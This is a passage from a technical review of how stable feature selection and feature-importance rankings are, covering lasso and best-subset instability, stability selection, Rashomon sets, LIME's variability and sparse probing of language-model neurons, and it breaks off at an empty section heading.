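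The size of the pool, p, has only a modest effect because the number of examples required grows with its logarithm, which is 6.9 for a thousand features and 12.8 for Gemma 3 4B's neurons. If a single neuron determined the target with β = σ, and its closest substitute had a correlation of 0.7 with it, the guarantee would require at least 400 examples. With a substitute at 0.99, it would require over 10,000. An effect a fifth as strong would require 25 times as many examples in each case. The guarantee is for a linear model and is conservative, so smaller samples may well be enough.

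Correlation among the irrelevant features doesn't reduce the margin. Guo, Zhu and Fan give an example with 100 features, where the two relevant ones are independent of the other 98 and those 98 are correlated with one another. As that correlation approaches 1, an older guarantee requires ever stronger effects, while the effect strength required by their guarantee stays the same.

Correlation among irrelevant features can make the relevant one easier to find. Roy, Tewari and Zhu (2023), in *Understanding Best Subset Selection*, simulated one relevant feature with a weak effect (β = 0.1, σ = 1) and 1,999 irrelevant ones, using 500 examples. As the irrelevant features became more alike, a fast approximation to best subset selection recovered the relevant one more often. Each independent irrelevant feature is a separate chance for noise to produce a better fit, while a group of near-copies is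 in effect a single chance. A rough calculation suggests that the relevant feature would be selected only about 10% of the time if the irrelevant features were independent, and about 89% of the time if they were all near-copies of one another.

The guarantee also covers searches that stop slightly short of the optimum. If the margin is large enough, any set of the right size whose squared error is within a certain fraction of nτ of the best is the right set. The analyst then doesn't need to prove that the set is optimal, though in practice the analyst doesn't know the margin. Finding such a set may still be hard. *Lower Bounds on the Performance of Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Sparse Linear Regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, there are some datasets with strong multicollinearity on which every fast method predicts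 substantially worse than the best possible method.

The lasso occasionally succeeds where best subset selection fails. Guo, Zhu and Fan construct an example with four features in which the first two reproduce the target as well as the last two. Best subset selection cannot distinguish between the pairs, while the lasso picks the first because that pair needs smaller coefficients. The first pair is correct in their example, but the lasso would be wrong if the target came from the other pair.

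### Why a sparse method can't always be stable

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove a general conflict between sparsity and algorithmic stability in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*. In learning theory, a method is uniformly stable if changing one training example changes its loss at any test point by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. Xu and colleagues conclude that the lasso can't be stable in this sense, while regression with a squared penalty is stable but not sparse.

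Two duplicate features are enough to make the chosen set unstable. Suppose that in a million training examples x1, x2 and y are always equal, at either 1 or −1, and that one more example breaks the tie. If that example has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 1, the lasso puts all the weight on x1. If it has x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and y = 1, the lasso puts all the weight on x2. At a test point with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the prediction is nearly 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and a larger training set wouldn't reduce the difference. Best subset selection at k = 1 does the same. Ridge regression, with a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of examples n, gives the features almost equal weights, and the effect of the last example shrinks as 1/n.

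This argument assumes that a sparse method drops one of two duplicate features. A method can also be sparse by dropping features unrelated to the target, which does not harm stability. The elastic net drops unrelated features but keeps both duplicates. *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* (Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio, 2009) proves that penalties that are strongly convex on bounded domains give uniform stability, and the ridge term makes the elastic net's penalty strongly convex.

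The theorem also describes a worst case. The prediction gets worse at a point where x1 and x2 disagree, which almost never happened in training. If they continue to agree, the predictions barely change and someone who only wants predictions can ignore the problem, but the list of features still changes completely. The theorem does not rule out a sparse method returning the same list nearly every time on data with a large identifiability margin, though exact duplicates have a margin of zero.

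### First-mover bias in boosted trees

Gradient boosting, a widely used method for tabular data, adds up many small decision trees, each built by greedily choosing splits to fit the errors left by earlier trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this gives an advantage to whichever of several correlated features the model happens to use first. The first tree removes part of the signal that the features share, and what remains slightly favours the feature it used. This advantage accumulates over many trees, so SHAP assigns most of the group's importance to one arbitrary member.

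One experiment used five features with equal true importance and a correlation of 0.9. As a single model gained trees, the top feature's share of the group's importance kept rising. The share stayed flat when the same total number of trees was divided among separately trained models and their results were averaged. This is good evidence that the dependence between successive trees causes importance to concentrate in one feature.

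Making the model bigger therefore makes its explanation less reproducible. At a correlation of 0.9, the usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.958 on a stability scale where 1 means repeated runs give identical rankings. One large model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and DASH, the researchers' method of averaging SHAP values over varied models, scored 0.977. These differences are small, but the gain was larger on a breast cancer dataset, where DASH raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925. Retraining with different random seeds and averaging reached about 0.86, so most of the improvement came from using independent models.

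In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) also derive how unevenly credit should be divided between two features with correlation ρ. Once the model has used one feature, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is left to use. They assume that the numbers of splits follow the same proportion, which gives the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, or 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratios were much lower, at 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth three and 1.9 for depth six. They attribute part of the shortfall to the fact that one split captures only about 64% of a normally distributed feature's variance. For depth six, the ratio was already 1.65 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of that imbalance must have another cause. The formula is useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but not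 its size.

### Rankings that are faithful, stable and complete

The main result of *The Attribution Impossibility* concerns rankings of features by importance. It defines three properties:

- a ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's importance score for j is higher;
- it is stable if it is the same for every model in the class, such as all the models that different random seeds could produce;
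- it is complete if it orders every pair of features.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model in the class scores j higher and another scores k higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must keep j above k for every model, including the one that scores k higher, and for that model the ranking isn't faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the language Lean, where it needs no assumption besides the Rashomon property.

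The proof is short because the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The theorem applies to a real dataset only if models disagree about the order of the two features. Caraker and colleagues show that they will if the model class contains a version of each model with the two features swapped, and the features are interchangeable, meaning that the swap leaves the expected loss unchanged. Real features are rarely interchangeable in this strict sense. The definition of stability is also strict, since a ranking that held in 99% of retrained models would fail it.

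In the running example, the lasso keeps all three features at every λ between 0 and 0.7. This is a counterexample to another claim in their paper, that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from every correlated group, however weak the correlation.

The theorem's argument applies to a list of k features only if the cut-off falls between two substitutes. If the list includes both or neither, the models can rank them differently and still give the same list. A longer list may therefore be more stable than a shorter one if its cut-off doesn't separate substitutes.

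Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common such disagreement is. They trained 20 boosted models on each, changing only the random seed, and computed SHAP importances. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 for which more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one pair correlated above 0.5, and 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

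They call 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the survey can also overestimate instability. Three dissenting models are enough to make a pair count as unstable, and a pair with a true dissent rate of only 5% would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for such a false positive, which may account for part of the difference between small and large datasets. The figure is also a poor measure of how much of each ranking is unstable, since a single unstable pair is enough for the ranking to count. On eight of the datasets, the rate varied between 50% and 75% with the depth and number of trees.

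Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also of similar importance to the model. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped, because age contributed about three times as much.

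The randomness can come from the training procedure or from the data. XGBoost, the boosting software used in most of these tests, produces the same model for every seed unless it randomly samples rows or columns for each tree. Caraker and colleagues turned off this sampling and trained each model on a different 80% of the breast cancer data. They found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when only the sampling within training varied. Fixing the seed would therefore hide the instability only until the model was trained on new data.

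In a simulated lending system with five income-related features correlated at 0.7, for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, at least one of 25 retrained models would have given a different main reason for the rejection. Averaging the feature importances over all 25 models gives each applicant a single answer, and Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting near-ties as ties. But the average describes all 25 models, and the lender used only one of them to make the decision.

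## Measuring stability and listing near-equal sets

To see how much a selected set depends on chance, an analyst can repeat the search on resampled data and check which features it selects again, or keep the original data and list every set that fits it almost as well as the best one. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same features.

### Comparing lists from resampled data

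The usual procedure is to draw several bootstrap samples, run the same search on each, and average the Jaccard overlap over all pairs of selected feature lists. This average is hard to interpret alone because random lists overlap too. If a method picks 8 of 10 features at random, any two of its lists share at least 6, and their overlap averages 0.67. If it picks only 2 of the 10 at random, the average is 0.14.

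The average overlap between Cavus and colleagues' lists of hallucination neurons was as low as 0.45. This is far above chance, since two random lists of 22 neurons out of 348,160 would share a neuron only about once in 700 attempts. The same overlap would be no better than chance for Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations of digit images, which kept about 64% of the pixels, because two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.47.

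Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found 15 stability measures in the literature, none of which had all five properties they wanted. A good measure should work for lists of different lengths, fall whenever the selection becomes more variable, and have fixed bounds. It should reach its maximum only when all the lists are identical, and random lists should get the same average score whatever their length. Their own index has all five properties:

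Φ = 1 − (average of s_j² over all p features) / ((k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p))

s_j² = M/(M − 1) × f_j(1 − f_j)

Here M is the number of lists, f_j is the share of them that include feature j, and k̄ is their average length. A feature that appears in every list or in none adds nothing to the numerator. The denominator is the numerator's expected value for random lists, so Φ is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones.

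If every list has k features, the formula reduces to an older index that Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed after noting that repeated runs of forward selection can return different features:

Φ = (r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

where r is the average number of features that two lists share, and k²/p is the number that two random lists share on average.

| Two lists of | Features shared | Jaccard overlap | Average overlap by chance | Φ |
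|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 20 from 1,000 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 8 from 10 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 8 from 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.25 |

The last pair has the second-highest Jaccard overlap in the table, although two lists of that length can't share fewer features.

Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of how well several raters agree when they sort items into categories. Here the raters are the resamples, the items are the features, and the categories are selected and not selected. Nogueira and colleagues use this link to get confidence intervals and a test for whether two methods differ in stability. They also borrow a rough scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. The confidence intervals account for the limited number of resamples, but not for the resamples all coming from one dataset. Any two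 bootstrap samples share many examples, so their feature lists probably agree more than lists from two fresh datasets would.

A stable list can also be wrong. On any large sample of the running example, forward stepwise selection at k = 2 picks x3 first, so x3 would appear in every list even though the target doesn't depend on it.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use resampling to choose the features as well as to check them:

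1. Draw about 100 random subsamples, each containing half of the examples.
2. Run the same selection method on each one.
3. Compute each feature's selection frequency, the share of subsamples in which the method selected it.
4. Keep the features whose frequency is at least π.

If the analyst tries several penalties, each feature's score is its highest selection frequency across them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that thresholds on this score between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results.

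The method comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where q is the average number of features selected per subsample. With p = 1,000, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, or at most one false feature for every two datasets on average.

The bound follows from splitting the data into two non-overlapping halves. If the method is at least as good as random picking, and every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected, it selects any given irrelevant feature from one half with a probability of at most q/p = 0.02. The halves are independent, so it selects the feature from both with a probability of at most 0.0004. A feature with a selection frequency of 0.9 must be selected from both halves in at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 80% of the splits. For an irrelevant feature, the expected share of such splits is at most 0.0004, so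 the chance that the share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. Among a thousand irrelevant features, the expected number that reach 0.8 is therefore at most 0.5.

The bound allows the method to select many features from each subsample when the pool is large. With Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons and π = 0.9, the bound reaches 1 when the method selects about 528 neurons from each subsample.

The weak point is the assumption that irrelevant features have equal chances of selection. More precisely, they must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the pattern of selections. This holds if, for instance, they are independent of one another and of everything else. Neurons are unlikely to meet this condition, since some irrelevant ones will resemble relevant ones and others won't. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) calls the condition restrictive but adds that it seems far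 from necessary. A later version of the bound doesn't require exchangeability. It limits the expected number of selected features whose chance of selection is below average. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that these include all the irrelevant features only if exchangeability holds. The later bound therefore doesn't cover an irrelevant feature like x3, which the search selects nearly every time.

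In practice, the average number of false selections can fall below the bound or exceed it. In the simulations in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017), when the bound was 1, the average was 0.20 for the lasso, 1.27 for the group lasso, which selects features in groups, and 4.95 for SIOL, another structured method. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, argue that overestimating false selections, as the bound did for the lasso, makes stability selection return very few features. They integrate each feature's selection frequency over the range of penalties instead of taking the maximum, which gives bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter for the same amount of computing.

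Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They left six genes intact and shuffled the others across samples, so any shuffled gene selected was a mistake. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the intact genes above all the shuffled ones.

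A variant called the randomised lasso ranked all six intact genes highest. In every run, it gives each feature a random penalty between λ and λ/α, where α is a number below 1. This can remove features that the ordinary lasso selects for the wrong reason. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the ordinary lasso always selects x1, x2 and x3. Suppose each feature's penalty doubles with probability ½, independently of the others. The lasso still selects x1 and x2 every time, but it leaves out x3 whenever x3's penalty doubles and at least one of the other two doesn't. This happens in 3/8 of the runs, so the frequency of x3 falls to 0.625, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the correct pair, x1 and x2. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso with stability selection can find the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that the correlations satisfy a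 weaker condition and the effects are strong enough.

### When near-duplicates split the vote

Random penalties don't help with near-duplicates. If two features are almost identical, the method selects one in about half of the subsamples and the other in the rest, for the reasons in the previous section. Stability selection then drops both, because each has a frequency of only about 50%.

A rough calculation for the twin features in that section, with β = σ, 200 examples, a correlation of 0.99 and k = 1, gives a 60% chance that neither reaches a selection frequency of 0.9. The chance rises to 78% at a correlation of 0.999. Stability selection can therefore return an empty list even though x1 alone explains half of the target's variance, so an empty list is poor evidence that no feature matters.

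Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that the lasso splits votes in this way when given two equally good, slightly noisy copies of an important hidden variable. They also simulated datasets of 200 examples with ten such copies, ten features with weaker effects, and 80 irrelevant features. Any one of the copies would have been the best single feature for prediction, but in the dataset they show, many of the weaker features were selected more often than the copies. Across 1,000 simulations, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso for most list lengths.

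Faletto and Bien address this by counting votes for clusters of similar features. A cluster gets a vote from every subsample that selects at least one of its members, so a cluster containing both twins would have a frequency of 100%. If a cluster passes the threshold, a weighted average of its members can represent it in later regressions, with more weight on members that the subsamples selected more often. They show that this method keeps guarantees like those of ordinary stability selection.

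The analyst has to supply the clusters or estimate them, usually from correlations between pairs of features. Pairwise correlations can miss redundancy that involves more than two features. For example, a feature that is almost exactly the sum of four independent features with equal variance has a correlation of only about 0.5 with each, although the four together reproduce it almost exactly.

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* avoids clusters by checking whether a feature lies in the span of the selected set, meaning that a weighted sum of the selected features reproduces it. For a single feature, the measure is the R² from regressing it on the features selected in each subsample, averaged over all subsamples. If one twin is selected in half of the subsamples and the other twin in the rest, each scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.99. If the features are uncorrelated,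 the score is the selection frequency.

The stability of a set of features is the lowest average R² of any weighted combination of its members. This definition prevents the method from returning both twins in one set. The two are never selected in the same subsample, so their difference x1 − x2 has an average R² of only 0.005. The set {x1, x2} is therefore unstable, even though each member is stable. The search starts with an empty set and adds features until no addition would keep the stability above a threshold. Repeating the search along different random paths gives several alternative sets, such as {x1} and {x2}.

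Subspace similarity can replace Jaccard overlap. In a breast cancer dataset, the correlation is 0.974 between the genes H3F3A and EIF5B, and 0.994 between IL1RN and IAPP. The lists {H3F3A, IL1RN} and {EIF5B, IAPP} have no genes in common, so their Jaccard overlap is zero. Their subspace similarity would be about 0.97 if the two pairs were uncorrelated with each other.

On one synthetic dataset with a threshold of 0.8, stability selection returned no features and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection returned eight features, with an error of 9.20, and the subspace method returned 12, with an error of 0.32. The differences were smaller in a noisier simulation. Best subset selection without resampling had the same error as the subspace method, 0.19, and the subspace method's main advantage was that it reduced false positives from 0.77 to 0.08 per list. With the lasso as the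 underlying search, the subspace and cluster methods had equal errors and almost equal false positives. The false-positive counts use the subspace definition, which gives partial credit for substitutes, so they don't measure how often a method selected the exact features that generated the target.

A feature can also score high when no subsample selects it. If every subsample of the running example selected {x1, x2}, x3 would still score 0.72, and it would pass the threshold if it were less noisy. The measure helps find features that could replace the selected ones in a prediction, but an analyst who wants to know which neurons cause a behaviour would still have to intervene on them.

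### Listing every near-optimal support

The other approach is to report all the sets that fit one dataset about equally well. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used the term Rashomon effect for cases where many different models have nearly the same accuracy. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

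Liu and Lodi define it for supports, because a single support can have infinitely many near-optimal coefficients, whereas the number of supports is finite. Let v(S) be the lowest loss that any coefficients on support S can achieve, and let L* be the lowest loss of any support with at most k features. The support-level Rashomon set with tolerance ε is

{ S : |S| ≤ k and v(S) ≤ (1 + ε)L* }

Branch and bound can collect this set if it discards a node only when the node's lower bound exceeds 1 + ε times the best loss found so far, rather than as soon as the bound reaches the best loss. The solver stores every support it finds within this threshold and removes any that no longer qualify when a better solution lowers it. When no open nodes remain, the stored list is provably complete.

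In the running example at k = 1, ordinary branch and bound discarded the last node, whose lower bound was 1.00, because {x3} had a loss of 0.56. With a tolerance of 80%, the threshold would be 1.008, so the solver would keep the node and find {x2}, with a loss of 1.00. It would also keep {x1}, so the Rashomon set would contain all three single features.

Liu and Lodi collected supports for a synthetic yes-or-no target with 1,000 examples, 1,000 features and k = 10, using a tolerance of 10%. They also did this for the drug-discovery data, with k = 5. In both cases they kept only the best 1,000 supports, so the solver could also discard any node that couldn't improve on the thousandth-best support found so far. This makes the search manageable and still proves that the list contains the best 1,000. They chose the limit of 1,000, so it isn't an estimate of how many supports lie within 10% of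 the best.

Liu and Lodi measured each feature's importance on the synthetic data in two ways. Support frequency is the share of the 1,000 supports that include the feature. Model reliance is the increase in a model's loss after removing the feature's contribution without changing the other coefficients, and they report its range over all 1,000 models. Both measures mostly picked out the true features. The exception was feature 599, the stand-in for feature 600 mentioned earlier, which had importance scores similar to those of 600. An analyst with only the best support would have had no sign that 600 was a candidate.

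The drug-discovery list was used to choose between models. All 1,000 models on it have a low loss, so an analyst can pick the one with the best accuracy or calibration without running the search again.

Support frequencies can mislead, though. Near-duplicate features lower each other's frequencies here too, since some supports contain one and some contain the other. Irrelevant features can also inflate the number of near-equal supports. Suppose k is 10 and nine features account for nearly all of the achievable reduction in loss. Any of the other 991 features can take the last place with little effect on the loss, which gives 991 near-equal supports that differ only in an irrelevant feature. These would almost fill a list of 1,000. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) analyses this for uncorrelated components. If the tolerance is large enough to allow m unnecessary components, the Rashomon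 set contains every model that adds any m of them to the best one. With 990 spare components, there are 990 ways to add one and 489,555 ways to add two. A huge Rashomon set is therefore weak evidence of truly different explanations.

### Choosing the tolerance

The number of near-equal sets depends on a tolerance that has no natural value. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) adds a fixed amount to the best objective and describes a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. Liu and Lodi allow a 10% increase in the loss, including its ridge penalty. The effect of a percentage tolerance also depends on the noise level. The table shows the running example at k = 2 after adding independent noise to the target.

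| Support | Loss with noise variance 1 | Above the best | Loss with noise variance 12 | Above the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, x2} | 1.00 | 0% | 12.00 | 0% |
| {x1, x3} or {x2, x3} | 1.44 | 44% | 12.44 | 4% |
| {x3} | 1.56 | 56% | 12.56 | 5% |
| {x1} or {x2} | 2.00 | 100% | 13.00 | 8% |
| no features | 3.00 | 200% | 14.00 | 17% |

For the same features and effects, a tolerance of 10% gives one support when the noise variance is 1 and six when it is 12. With no noise, the best loss is zero, so no percentage tolerance would add a second support.

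*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts rarely know the right tolerance in advance. They get too few models if it is too low and may get billions if it is too high. The Rashomon set for decision trees can exceed 10¹² trees with only ten features and a depth of four. The paper's algorithm produces the trees in order, starting with the best, so an analyst can stop at any point and have the best ones. The analyst doesn't need to fix a tolerance before the search, but still has to decide how far down the list to go.

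### Sensitivity to the data and ties within it

Resampling measures how much the selected set depends on which examples the analyst collected, while enumeration finds sets with nearly equal loss on the examples at hand. In the two-sample example from the previous section, where the twins have a correlation of 0.99, x1 has a loss of about 0.99 in sample A and x2 about 1.00. Enumeration with a tolerance of 2% includes both, and resampling would also show that the choice between them is unreliable.

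With a million examples, the two methods would give different results. The loss with x2 would still be only about 0.5% higher than with x1, so enumeration with a 2% tolerance would list both. But every resample would select x1, because there would be more than enough data to distinguish them. The analyst could be confident that x1 is the better predictor, and the enumeration would correctly show that x2 is nearly as good.

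Resampling can also miss a tie. If two columns are exact copies and the software always takes the first, that column will have a selection frequency of 100%, whereas enumeration would list both.

Stability selection requires about 100 searches on half-size samples. For the lasso with more features than examples, Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that this takes 25 times as much computation as one fit on all the data, or about three times as much as ten-fold cross-validation. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, it took about 10 seconds on an ordinary processor of the time. Repeating an exact search takes much longer. Liu and Lodi's solver took 474 seconds to find the best support for the synthetic yes-or-no target with 1,000 features, so 100 runs at that speed would take about 13 hours. Halving the sample would probably make each run slower, since exact search tends to take longer with fewer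 examples.

Enumeration needs only one search, but a larger one. The solver discards fewer nodes because the threshold is looser, and it has to keep splitting a node after finding its best support in case the second-best also qualifies. Memory can also run out, so Liu and Lodi store, where possible, a single copy of the features that several supports share. For decision trees, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate method that doesn't guarantee a complete list but regularly recovers almost all of the Rashomon set, with orders of magnitude less time and memory.

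## Do the named inputs, neurons and dictionary features depend on the search?

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, names the inputs that matter most to a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016, and it works with any model that an analyst can query. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate many artificial inputs near the input x that needs explaining.
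2. Run the model f on each of them.
3. Give each artificial input z a weight π(z), which falls with its distance from x.
4. Choose K features and fit a linear model g to the outputs, using only those features.

The aim is to

minimise Σ π(z_i)(f(z_i) − g(z_i))² over linear models g with at most K nonzero coefficients

This is best subset selection with weighted examples, but LIME doesn't solve it exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed taking K features from the lasso path and refitting them by least squares, as the relaxed lasso does at w = 0. The documentation of lime, the Python package, offers several ways to choose the features:

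- forward selection adds features one at a time;
- lasso path chooses features from the path of lasso solutions;
- highest weights fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest product of absolute weight and input value;
- auto, the default, uses forward selection for up to 6 features and highest weights for more.

For tables, the package lists 10 features by default, and for that number it uses the highest-weights search. Asking for 6 features instead changes the search as well as the length of the list, so the shorter list may include features that the longer one leaves out.

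According to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the R version of highest weights ranks features by absolute weight alone. This makes no difference when every feature equals 1 at the explained input, as under the Python package's default settings for tables, where a feature records whether an artificial input falls in the same range or category as x. If the analyst keeps the original numbers, the two versions can select different features. The order of the list also depends on the ranking method chosen. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes three for LIME: by coefficient times value, by order of entry into the lasso path, or by order of entry into a variant of that path that never drops a feature.

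### Why LIME's samples matter more than its search

LIME's Python and R packages sample each variable separately, which removes the correlations between them, as Gruber points out in *LIME and Sampling*. Correlated inputs therefore cause LIME's searches less trouble than they would in the original data. Suppose a model computes x1 + x2 from the running example, and the table also contains x3. In the original data, forward stepwise picks x3 first. In LIME's artificial data, x3 is independent of x1 and x2 and uncorrelated with the output, so all three searches return {x1, x2} given enough samples.

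The drawback is that many of the artificial inputs are unrealistic. A sampled tumour might have a large perimeter and a tiny area, so the explanation depends partly on how the model treats tumours that don't occur in reality. Gruber didn't encounter this problem in practice. Separate sampling also can't undo arbitrary outcomes of training, such as a boosted model's reliance on one of two interchangeable features.

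The searches can disagree even when the features are independent. Suppose feature A equals 1 in 2% of the artificial inputs and has a weight of 0.3, while feature B equals 1 in half of them and has a weight of 0.2. Highest weights ranks A above B. But ignoring the distance weights, A explains a variance of 0.3² × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.002, and B explains 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, so forward selection picks B before A. It's unclear how often this happens with real models, because experiments on LIME's stability have concentrated on the random sample of artificial inputs.

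Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times on the same model and the same input, with 1,000 new artificial inputs each time. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the runs' lists.

| Model and input | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Known formula with five inputs | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
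| Neural network, sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Neural network, sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

For the breast cancer model, the top two features were always the same, but their order varied. One came first in 15 runs and the other in 5, which gives an overlap of 0.61 for the top feature. The features in fourth and fifth place also varied.

Such disagreements arise where a list's cut-off falls between two features with nearly equal effects, even if the features are independent. According to the known formula, the output's slope at the chosen point is 18 for x3, about 11 for both x1 and x2, 5.2 for x4 and 5 for x5. LIME always put x3 first. The overlaps imply that its choice between x1 and x2 for second place split 17 to 3, and that its choice between x4 and x5 split about evenly.

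The sepsis network had 600 inputs because LIME treats each of 25 measurements at each of 24 hours as a separate feature. Two lists of five features had about two in common for one patient and between one and two for the other. Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear model with a few features may not be a suitable approximation to such a network.

Their remedy, S-LIME, tests each choice as the lasso path makes it. Let c1 and c2 be the two leading candidates' average products with the residual. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

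c1 − c2 > z_α √(2s²/n)

where s² is the variance of the difference between the two products, n is the number of artificial inputs and z_α sets the confidence level. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have its own random error. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many inputs it would need and starts again. At a 5% error rate, for example, a lead of 0.5 in units of √(2s²/n) calls for about 11 times as many inputs. A cap on n stops the search from running forever when two features are exactly tied.

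S-LIME raised the top-five overlap for breast cancer from 0.59 to 0.85 using up to 10,000 artificial inputs. Using up to 100,000, it raised the two sepsis figures from 0.26 to 1.00 and from 0.18 to 0.78. So most of this instability is avoidable. Gruber also found that larger samples made LIME's weights much steadier on housing and bicycle-rental data.

With a larger sample, the selected features still depend on other settings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines how LIME's lists vary with the random draw and with the settings for sample size and proximity. The selected features also depend on the explanation method. *The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) applied three methods to random forests: LIME, SHAP and one that measures how much accuracy falls when a feature is shuffled. Averaging over more runs made each method's selection less variable, but the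 three didn't necessarily converge on the same features. All three selections improved predictions on new data, by amounts that didn't differ significantly, so predictive accuracy gave no reason to prefer one list.

### Comparing searches for neurons

Gurnee and colleagues ran into the same limitation in 2023, when they compared several searches for sparse probes. They tested more than 100 properties of text on seven Pythia models, which are open language models that are small by present standards (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). The properties included the language of a European Parliament document, the programming language of a file, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. For each model, layer and property, they selected 1 to 8 neurons and retrained a logistic regression on them. They scored the regression on new text by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall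 R.

The simplest search ranks neurons by mean difference, the gap between a neuron's average activation when the property is present and when it is absent. Another fits a probe on many neurons with a lasso penalty and ranks the neurons by the size of their coefficients. Gurnee and colleagues also used exact search, which they called optimal sparse probing.

At k = 1, the average F1 was 0.832 for mean difference, the simplest ranking, and 0.831 for exact search. At k = 8, exact search averaged 0.902, about 0.01 above mean difference (0.890) and slightly below the lasso ranking (0.906), while random neurons scored 0.755. Exact search took 53 seconds, nearly 180 times as long as mean difference, which took 0.3 seconds.

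These figures are good evidence that simple rankings find useful neurons, but weak evidence that exact search is unnecessary, because an exact search can't score worse than a heuristic on the objective and candidates it searches. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, lists the published code's defaults, which explain how the exact search could score worse here. A filter first keeps the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, out of the thousands in a layer. Neurons that are useful only in combination, like a and b in the greedy-search example, would probably not pass this filter. The cutting-plane solver then has 60 seconds for each k. Fifty neurons have about 537 million subsets of eight, and the solver often hit the time limit and returned its best set so far without proving it was optimal.

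The solver also minimised a different loss from the one used to fit the final probe. It used the hinge loss plus a ridge penalty, and the hinge loss ignores examples that the probe classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. The final probe was a logistic regression fitted afterwards, and its F1 score was measured on new text. The eight neurons that are best for the hinge loss on the training data may therefore not give the highest F1.

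F1 does not measure which neurons a method chose. Two methods could select entirely different neurons for every property and still have the same average F1, because many sets of neurons can have almost the same loss.

The averages also mix cases where the search probably matters with cases where it doesn't. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text is Python code. Almost any search will find a neuron that stands out that clearly. In the early layers, many neurons responded to long lists of unrelated phrases, and the model represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of them, so ranking neurons one at a time is more likely to go wrong there.

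### Adaptive thresholding

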